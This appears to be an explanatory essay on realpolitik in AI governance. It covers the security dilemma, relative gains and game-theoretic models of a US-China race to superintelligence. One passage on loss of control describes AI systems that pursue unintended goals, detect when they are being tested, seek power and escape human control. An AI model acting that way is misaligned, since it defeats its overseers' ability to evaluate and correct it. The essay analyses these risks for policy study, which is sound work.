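# Realpolitik in international AI governance: reducing shared risks while states pursue their own interests

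## What is Realpolitik, and how does it apply to AI?

Realpolitik is foreign policy guided by power, interests and what is achievable, rather than by ideals or ideology. International AI governance covers the treaties, informal understandings and working contacts through which governments try to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence across borders. Applying realpolitik to AI governance means working out what governments that distrust each other would agree to, and keep to, when each also wants the wealth and military strength that AI brings. The United States and China matter most because their companies lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

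### Rochau's idea and its later life

August Ludwig von Rochau coined the word in *Foundations of Realpolitik* (1853), which he wrote for fellow German liberals after the revolutions of 1848 failed to bring the united Germany under the rule of law that they had hoped for. He thought his side had spent too long on who ought to govern. He wrote that practical politics has to start from the fact that "power alone can rule", and he compared the law of the strong in politics to gravity in the physical world. He believed that a right has authority only as far as some power backs it, but he rejected the idea that might makes right as an immoral fallacy.

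Rochau was writing about politics inside the German states, and others later applied the idea to foreign policy. But he had already discussed making peace with enemies in a footnote. He says that even a great state may have to come to terms with a common brigand chief, and gives the example of José María, a bandit in Spain under King Ferdinand VII. In Rochau's view, if the government truly lacked the means to destroy him, making peace was "a perfectly proper policy", though only for a wretched government in a state that had sunk very low. This judgment depends on how much power the government actually had. An American hawk who thinks the United States can win an AI race outright and a diplomat who thinks it cannot may both be reasoning as Rochau did. They disagree about how much power each side has.

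The historian John Bew, in *The Real Origins of Realpolitik*, stresses that Rochau meant Realpolitik as a way of thinking, a "measuring and weighing and calculating of facts", and that he counted beliefs among the facts. Rochau dismissed dreams of eternal peace that had no force behind them, but he also warned that "the craziest chimera may become a very serious realpolitical matter". This warning applies to superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all relevant cognitive work. Someone who thinks ASI is a fantasy still has to reckon with a rival government that believes in it.

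Most people now connect the word with Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor who united Germany through diplomacy and force. This is a little unfair to both Rochau and Bismarck. Rochau opposed Bismarck until his own death in 1873, as Bew recounts, and Bismarck never used the term, according to the political scientist Rajan Menon in *Realpolitik or Realism?*, a review of Bew's book. Henry Kissinger, who ran much of American foreign policy under President Richard Nixon, disowned it too. "I don't think I have ever used that term," he said in 2009, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Idealist Roots of Realpolitik*. Still, his record shows what people mean by it. At the Moscow summit of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting missile defences and long-range missiles, and The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* points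 out that the Nixon administration went on competing with Moscow. Realpolitik has quite often meant making a deal with a rival, so hostility to that rival is a poor sign of whether a policy is Realpolitik.

Realism, unlike realpolitik, is a theory of how states behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes a family of views on which states are the main actors, pursue their own security and national interests, and struggle for power. Accepting this theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for making shrewd policy. Still, realism and realpolitik overlap. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, also wanted his theory to guide policy, and Menon finds nothing in Rochau that a traditional realist would reject. "Realpolitik" is also commonly used in a harsher sense, to mean that ethics has no place in politics.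 Rochau, however, thought that politics had moral duties but only a limited ability to fulfill them.

### Why a shared danger may not produce cooperation

A national interest is what a government takes its state to need, chiefly survival, security, prosperity and standing. This is open to interpretation, and Morgenthau accepted that the content of the interest changes with time and culture. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that powers that benefit from the existing order tend to present their own interest as everybody's. A state that leads in AI and proposes a worldwide halt for the good of humanity should expect the state in second place to accuse it of doing this. People who set out to bargain over interests can also badly misjudge the other side's. Carr and other realists of the 1930s believed that territorial concessions could satisfy Nazi Germany, as the Stanford Encyclopedia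 of Philosophy notes.

Even governments that read each other correctly still have to deal with the lack of a world government, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. Robert Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, because no authority can make and enforce law between states, a cooperative policy that would benefit both sides if both followed it may be disastrous for a state that follows it alone. Even sincere leaders cannot fully reassure each other, because they cannot bind their successors.

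This leads to the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that strong could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony, so it threatened other states largely regardless of British intentions. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it reasoned that Britain would gain if it alone built a line, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built one. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money and ended up roughly where it started. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never listed the fourth possibility, that neither side builds.

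Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attack is easier than defence. Where defence is both recognisable and strong, states can protect themselves without alarming others. AI's defensive and offensive uses look hard to tell apart. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI can improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it, and that nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts planes or missiles. Experts disagree about whether AI will make attack easier than defence. Some fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so cancel its nuclear deterrent, but the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate such attempts, even by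 a superintelligence.

The fear may do damage even if Fearon is right. Bismarck once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, yet he also said that no government which thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment. How strongly a state is tempted to act first depends on what it expects to lose by coming second. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly be catastrophic. Much of the argument over racing to ASI repeats that disagreement.

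States also worry about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) made this the core of his case against more optimistic theorists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He drew on Kenneth Waltz's remark that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?", not just whether both will gain.

Suppose state A has an AI capacity of 100 and state B has 80, on a scale both accept. A trade in chips and expertise would raise A to 110 and B to 100, making both stronger but shrinking A's lead from 20 to 10. If B might one day use its strength against A, then A has a reason to refuse the trade even though it would make A better off.

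Grieco's idea of a "sensitivity coefficient" makes this a little more exact. Let V be a state's own gain, W its partner's gain, and k its sensitivity to a gap in the partner's favour. The deal is then worth

U = V − k(W − V)

to that state. For A this comes to 10 − 10k. With k at 0.5 the deal is worth 5 and A signs. With k at 1.5 it is worth −5 and A walks away, although nothing about the trade itself has changed. Between the United States and Canada k is presumably close to zero. Between states that plan for war with each other it may be large.

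In theory, B can close the gap by giving A 5 of its 20. Each side then gains 15, and A should sign whatever its k. Grieco calls such transfers side-payments and gives real cases, including the subsidies that helped attract Italy and Ireland to the European Monetary System. He describes states as "defensive positionalists", which fear that a gap will favour the other side but do not necessarily want to dominate. Some of the theorists he was arguing with expected relative gains to matter only in security affairs, or only where states compete for something like status. Governments see AI as a source of military power and prestige as well as money, so concern about relative gains probably applies to AI on either view.

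### Which AI risks do rivals share?

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of an AI race into three: a rival overtakes you, the race sets off a war, or people lose control of the AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison (2023) raise a fourth, asking whether AI will let individuals and small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. For diplomacy, the important question about each of these four risks is who would be harmed.

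Misuse of AI by third parties threatens both rivals. Kissinger and Allison draw a parallel with nuclear weapons. A bomb stolen in one superpower could have gone off in the other, so both found it worthwhile to discuss how they guarded their arsenals. The two writers call such topics "islands of shared interests". These interests overlap only partly, since a government might well tolerate hackers who attack only its rival. Agreement would probably come more easily on engineered pathogens, which spread across borders, than on cybercrime.

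Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers train these systems by rewarding their behaviour, which reveals little about why they behave that way. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once it is in use. Testing only partly solves this problem, because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. More power and resources would also help a system achieve almost any goal. A superintelligence that escaped either Chinese or American control would endanger people in both countries, which is why Rendall and colleagues say that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control.

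Fearon questions the premise, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and they cite a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either way. A government that sides with Fearon will see little reason to give anything up for protection, so a common interest in avoiding this risk can help diplomacy only once both governments believe in the danger.

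The risk of war through miscalculation is easier for a sceptic to accept, since it doesn't depend on superintelligence. AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. It also makes the balance of power harder to judge, so both sides may think they would win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping recognised part of this risk in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, recalls that statement and argues that neither side can safely race ahead without engaging the other on grave risks.

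Domination by a rival differs from the other risks because each state reduces its own risk by increasing its rival's. If China gained a decisive lead, the United States would lose, and vice versa. Analysts disagree about whether such a lead is possible, and some think espionage would soon erase it, but a government cannot count on that.

The same capabilities produce all four risks, so reducing one may increase another. Slower development might leave more time for safety research and make loss of control less likely, but it might also let the rival catch up. An official who worries about both loss of control and domination by the rival will trade one risk against the other, and one who fears domination enough may accept a serious chance of losing control. Two governments can therefore agree entirely about the shared risks and still do very little about them.

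### What governments can do

States' options depend partly on hardware. Developers train and run frontier models on thousands of specialised chips housed in data centres. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed some years ago that chip factories are expensive and stay where they are, unlike software, which is cheap and spreads easily. At that time, American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated the supply of equipment for making AI chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips still comes from Taiwan, which is a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Because chips and data centres are physical, governments can restrict, threaten and perhaps inspect them, which is hard to do with algorithms. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make ASI possible, in the long run, on widely accessible hardware, so this advantage may not last.

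Hardware also helps explain why the United States and China dominate AI. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison wrote that only these two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and in 2026 Rendall and colleagues still placed them at the forefront. Unlike in the nuclear age, private companies do most of the development, so either government can keep its promises only to the extent that it controls its own firms.

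Either government can respond in three ways.

- **Acting alone.** A state can regulate its own developers, guard its own laboratories and pay for safety research. It can also give the results away. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer.
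- **Acting against the rival.** This includes trying to outpace it, denial (keeping chips, models or know-how from it, mainly through export controls) and deterrence (threatening to make a dangerous project fail or cost too much).
- **Acting with the rival.** The modest end is a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Joint safety research asks for more. At the far end stands a moratorium, an agreed halt to some kind of AI development until stated conditions are met, which would need verification, some means for each side to check that the other complies.

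Kissinger and Allison wrote that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They put their hopes instead in talks about specific dangers.

In practice a government will pursue all three at once, as Nixon's did, and the three interfere with each other. Export controls may slow a rival down but also lead it to believe that any offer of talks is a trick. They may also give the state imposing them something to bargain with, through what diplomats call linkage, in which a state offers progress on one issue in return for concessions on another.

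## Is racing the rational choice for a self-interested state?

The usual case for racing is that a state does better by pushing ahead whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state wins, and if the rival pushes ahead too, the state avoids being left behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments alarmed enough about AI to want a safety treaty would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake. He expected any such treaty to be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him alongside a newer argument by the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and that a country under attack can fire back. He thinks that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that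 can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, is the same act as "firing" it. On his view, a state that kept a promise not to build AGI would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival broke the same promise.

Whether this is right depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and game theory gives a way to write that down.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed each other. In a trust game, or stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit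 if not. This game has two stable outcomes, in which neither hunter gains by changing only their own choice.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simple model for RAND that can produce either game. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to race, which is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

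Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. If c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the state's own first and its rival's second.

| c = 1 | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A state that races gets 7 rather than 6 if its rival is careful, and 5 rather than 3 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The next case raises c to 3 and keeps everything else the same.

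| c = 3 | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **State races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a careful rival now yields only 5, so a state that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. But because this is a trust game, a state that expects its rival to race will still race, since racing then yields 3 and being careful yields 1.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when c rises above (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 0.25 × 8 = 2. This threshold is the extra chance of winning that a state gains by haste, multiplied by the winner's advantage. A government will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma if it believes the winner gets far more than the loser and cutting corners adds a lot of speed but little danger. It will see a trust game if it thinks the added danger outweighs what it could gain by haste.

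The model of Abraham and colleagues implies that a state in a trust game does better to be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. The worse a catastrophe would be, the less trust the state needs before holding back. It has to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival when c = 3, but only one-quarter sure when c = 8.

Ash wrote that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The LessWrong post shows that this threshold is too high for most people who take doom seriously. Suppose that nothing changes if neither side builds ASI, and that a state building alone either wins or loses control. If doom is r times as bad as winning is good, a state whose rival holds back does best to hold back too once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good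 (r = 1), and it falls to 10% for r = 9 and 1% for r = 99.

That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival that cheats. But the worse that loss would be, the more confidence a state needs in its rival before it can sensibly hold back, so Ash's worry still matters. The post also describes a game called deadlock, in which there is no dilemma. A state that expects to win and thinks the risk small may prefer a race to a mutual halt. An American hawk who is confident of the American lead could be in this position, and no amount of verification would then make a halt attractive.

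### Playing more than once

Governments can reconsider whether to race. Abraham and colleagues also let their two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI fails to arrive in a given round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with c = 1, mutual care becomes stable if a country earns at least (1 − p)/p more per round when both are careful than it would by racing alone. If AGI is distant, with p = 0.9, an extra 0.11 per round is enough, but with p = 0.5 the country needs an extra 1. This offers little reassurance if the faster developer also earns more along the way, which seems quite likely for companies selling AI products.

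Each country can also threaten to race forever if the other races once, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. This can keep both sides careful while AGI is far off, provided that in the meantime they do better when both are careful than when both race, and that each can tell when the other has cheated. As AGI approaches, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating, so the threat loses its force. Ash makes a similar point about retaliation.

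A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players who would get the most economic growth by cooperating but who end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come out of AGI breakthroughs, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with goals its makers did not intend. Since repetition can help in one model and hurts in the other, neither result should carry much weight until its assumptions are examined. In both models, cooperation becomes easier as the shared danger grows.

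### Does it help to know how far along the rival is?

Formal models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (journal version 2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other.

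This would be a problem for diplomacy, much of which involves sharing information with the other side. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the best-performing team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a state's performance is its research capability minus what it gives up for safety, and the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. A high m fits a technology that improves on an existing one by well-understood steps, while a low m fits one where researchers are still looking for an idea that works.

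More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety can decide the outcome. When two states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less because the leader is likely to win anyway. When they learn that they are nearly level, they cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so risk is usually lower when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

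The atomic bomb is an example of the harm that ignorance of a rival's progress can do. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay while his colleagues did more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans put speed first partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

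For AI, this suggests that exchanging information about capabilities could backfire if the United States and China turned out to be nearly level and both believed that a small lead would be decisive. In a trust game, however, information about whether a rival is keeping a promise can only help a state that wants to cooperate.

### When would a state stop of its own accord?

In both Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, a disaster is no worse for a state than total defeat by a bitter enemy. This excludes the belief that would most restrain a state, which is that disaster would be worse than such a defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a purely self-interested state would pause ASI development. Their model is simple enough for readers to check. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has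 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

It has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Five quantities matter.

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's head start, taking together things like computing power, research progress and GDP. At parity it is zero.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
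- The cost of uncontrolled ASI (C) falls on both states, whichever of them lost control. On the same scale as the wins and losses, a catastrophe is worth −C.
- Uncertainty (σ) determines how much luck there is in the race. If σ is close to zero, the slightest lead guarantees victory.
- The safety level (s) is the chance that the winner keeps control. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

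When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

which is 50% at parity. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and at parity this takes the racer's chance from 50% to 82%. The pausing state is left with 18%.

The expected payoff to state i, when its rival is state j, is then

EUᵢ = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

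If i wins, it gets 1 with probability sᵢ and −C otherwise. If i loses, its payoff depends on how careful j was. It gets 1 − W if j keeps control and −C if j doesn't.

Roussel and colleagues find the thresholds by asking when pausing and racing pay the same. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. It will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

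and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Applying both formulas to both states gives four thresholds.

At parity, L is 0.5. With W = 1, the lower threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, and the upper threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. If C is 1, a state that races while its rival pauses can expect 0.57, more than the 0.50 it would get if both paused, so both race. If C is 4, racing alone brings only 0.20, which makes a mutual pause stable, though a mutual race is stable too. If C is 10, each state does better to pause whatever the other does.

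Other assumptions move the thresholds a good deal.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses, once C passes | Pauses even if the rival races, once C passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader with an 80% chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.95 |
| Laggard with a 20% chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.14 | 14.78 |

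Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after the stable outcomes in each. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. When the states are equally matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Preemption occurs if C is below 1.59, Trust if C is between 1.59 and 8.86, and Safe Harmony, where both states pause, if C is higher. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and C is 3, the leader pauses because C is above its threshold of 2.95, and the laggard races because C is below its threshold of 3.14. The leader's chance of winning then falls to 47%, but it still does slightly better by pausing, with an expected payoff of 0.234 compared with 0.230 if it races.

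When the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the Subversion world covers only values of C from 2.95 to 3.14. At 90%, it covers values from about 0.97 to 3.66. A big lead makes the leader more willing to stop and the laggard less willing, which is a problem for any plan in which the stronger side stops first and waits for the weaker one to follow.

Other models suggest that a laggard's willingness to take risks depends on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a laggard that is only moderately adversarial, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. The leader may also be able to persuade the laggard to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.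 Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides keep benefiting from it. It is a version of the side-payment that Grieco thought could overcome worries about relative gains.

With W = 1 and a safe loss worth 0, a government's C measures how much worse it considers a catastrophe than defeat, in units of the gap between victory and defeat. A general who thinks subjugation by the enemy is about as bad as extinction has a C close to zero and will want to race. Someone who thinks the gap between defeat and extinction is ten times the gap between victory and defeat has a C of 10 and will want to stop, even if no one else does. Plenty of people would find both positions reasonable.

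### Problems with the numbers

The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. Those are opinions about the danger of AI as a whole, but the model requires an estimate of the extra danger from racing.

If the risk is 5% instead, the lower threshold at parity rises from 1.59 to 2.93, as expected, but the upper one falls from 8.86 to 5.16, because the model ties speed to danger and a state that takes less risk also gets a smaller boost. If racing gave the same boost of 1.5 at a 5% risk, the thresholds would be 6.77 and about 32. A government that thinks it can go fast fairly safely would then need to fear catastrophe far more before it agreed to stop.

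The model also assumes that both states have the same C. Suppose instead that they are level, but one has a C of 3 and the other a C of 1. The state with the lower C races whatever its rival does. The other would have joined a mutual pause, but its C is well below the 8.86 needed for it to pause while its rival races, so it races too. Convincing one government of the danger therefore achieves little if the other remains unconvinced. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern has been growing since 2023, citing expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes, but none of these shows how a government compares a catastrophe with defeat.

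The most serious problem is that one state always wins in the payoff formula, even if both pause. The winner then gets its ASI with no risk, and the loser gets 1 − W, so a mutual "pause" is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium. Under the same formula, a state that pauses while its rival races keeps an 18% chance of winning.

Suppose instead that a state that stops cannot win, and that a mutual halt gives each side 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. At parity with W = 1, the lower threshold then rises from 1.59 to about 2.33. The upper threshold disappears because no value of C makes it worthwhile to halt alone. If the rival races, the state faces the 15% risk of catastrophe whether or not it races too, and racing gives it an even chance of winning. At parity, Safe Harmony and Subversion no longer occur, leaving the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, as Abraham and colleagues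 also found.

This weakens the suggestion that a sufficiently frightened state would stop unilaterally, but not the more useful claim that a mutual halt can be stable between selfish states if both fear a catastrophe enough.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The game is played only once, whereas a real state might pause and then resume once it stood to gain more from being first than from further safety work. The state that loses the race might also build its own ASI and lose control of it. Finally, the model treats each government as a single player, but an American president, who faces elections every four years, may find it rational to do things that are bad for the country over twenty years.

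### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They start from the payoffs they think a supporter of racing has in mind, then revise them step by step. The table gives the payoffs to the state making the choice, and only their order is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
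|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding what cooperation can achieve | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it could end in disaster in several ways, and solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of them. Someone could still misuse an obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent AGI from being completed. Competition might also lead people to gradually hand over control to AI. Many remedies for these problems are political, and faster AI progress doesn't make treaties and laws correspondingly faster to write.

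A race also undermines technical safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This counts against a common argument for racing, that slowing down would also slow safety researchers because they need advanced models to study. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test finds one.

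Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination. A state might need to be many steps ahead to overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival. Such a lead is hard to keep, because the rival can steal the trained model, learn from its outputs, or sabotage the data centres. Runaway acceleration from AI improving AI could produce a bigger lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. Abraham and colleagues accept that a laggard might benefit from following, and that a large enough benefit would change their game too.

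These revisions make racing less attractive without making it irrational. In the second row, racing is still better whatever the rival does. In the third, it is better against a rival that races and no worse against one that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer dominant at this point, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly better in every case. The case against racing therefore depends on the last revision, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and produces a trust game. They justify the increase by saying that cooperation would reduce the dangers and might also make war less likely. That is plausible, but it assumes that cooperation works, which is what hawks mainly dispute.

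*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues with hawks more cleverly, by starting from the assumptions that are supposed to justify a race and showing what else follows from them. The title refers to proposals that the United States should build ASI in a crash programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. The case for doing so assumes that ASI gives its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

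If so, China would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China failed to grasp what ASI meant, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could also try to keep its project secret, but that is hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. The United States needs good security to gain a lead, since China could otherwise steal the research, but that security also gives China more reason to attack.

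The hawk's assumptions also make loss of control look more dangerous. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. And for the AI to give one state a decisive advantage before others caught up, its abilities would probably have to grow very fast, leaving little time to check that the methods for controlling it still worked.

The last danger remains even if the United States wins and keeps control. Whoever commands the ASI, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, which weakens the argument for racing to save democracy from China.

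Katzke and Futerman infer that rational states face a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore say that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But 10 is a generous figure for mutual restraint. If the figure is 3, the state has to think the chance is at least one in two, and on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, at least one in three.

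### Who still has reason to race?

A government can reject Katzke and Futerman's argument by rejecting a premise they borrow from the hawks. It might think that AI will bring a large and growing military advantage without ever making the leader suddenly invincible. A rival would then have less reason to launch a desperate attack, and AI might improve slowly enough for people to keep control of it. Katzke and Futerman would answer that this justifies competing in AI generally, which they do not oppose, but not racing to ASI. However, the two can look much the same from outside, because frontier companies build general-purpose systems, and a government that wants the best AI for its economy and armed forces will be funding many of the data centres that a race to ASI would use.

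A government may also accept that ASI would be decisive but doubt that anyone will lose control of it. If it estimates the danger to be low enough, it again faces a prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if it expects to win. Game theory cannot show that its estimate is wrong.

A state may also fear a catastrophe and still expect its rival to cheat. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States is about to develop ASI and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If American leaders regard these two outcomes as equally bad, they will choose the 10% risk, even though it endangers all of humanity. When his colleagues worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better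 to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk, but a government that puts its own survival first will not make that choice.

However, states may be able to change the 20%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race whatever it does. They think this situation is unrealistic, because racing gives the rival a reason to race too, while holding back makes the rival less likely to do so. If an agreement with China reduced the 20% to 5%, American leaders with the same fears and selfish aims would do better to hold back. If they thought China would sign and then carry on in secret, the figure might stay at 20%, and they would race.

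## Are the United States and China really racing, and for what?

An American president deciding whether to hold back on AI has to guess how China would respond, which depends on what China wants. A country might want to build superintelligence first, sell the most AI abroad, or get the most use out of AI at home, and it can compete hard for one of these while caring little about the others. Even so, American politicians often talk as if both countries were pursuing the same goal.

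### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In its epigraph, Trump calls on the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Yale researcher Emmie Hine, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, finds only three substantive references to China in the plan, but thinks its whole premise is a race in which China is the main competitor. She also sees more continuity between presidents than people often assume, since Joe Biden built his AI policy around countering China too.

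Trump himself has put it more bluntly, telling reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 24 September, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how his administration threatened to leave international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate as well.

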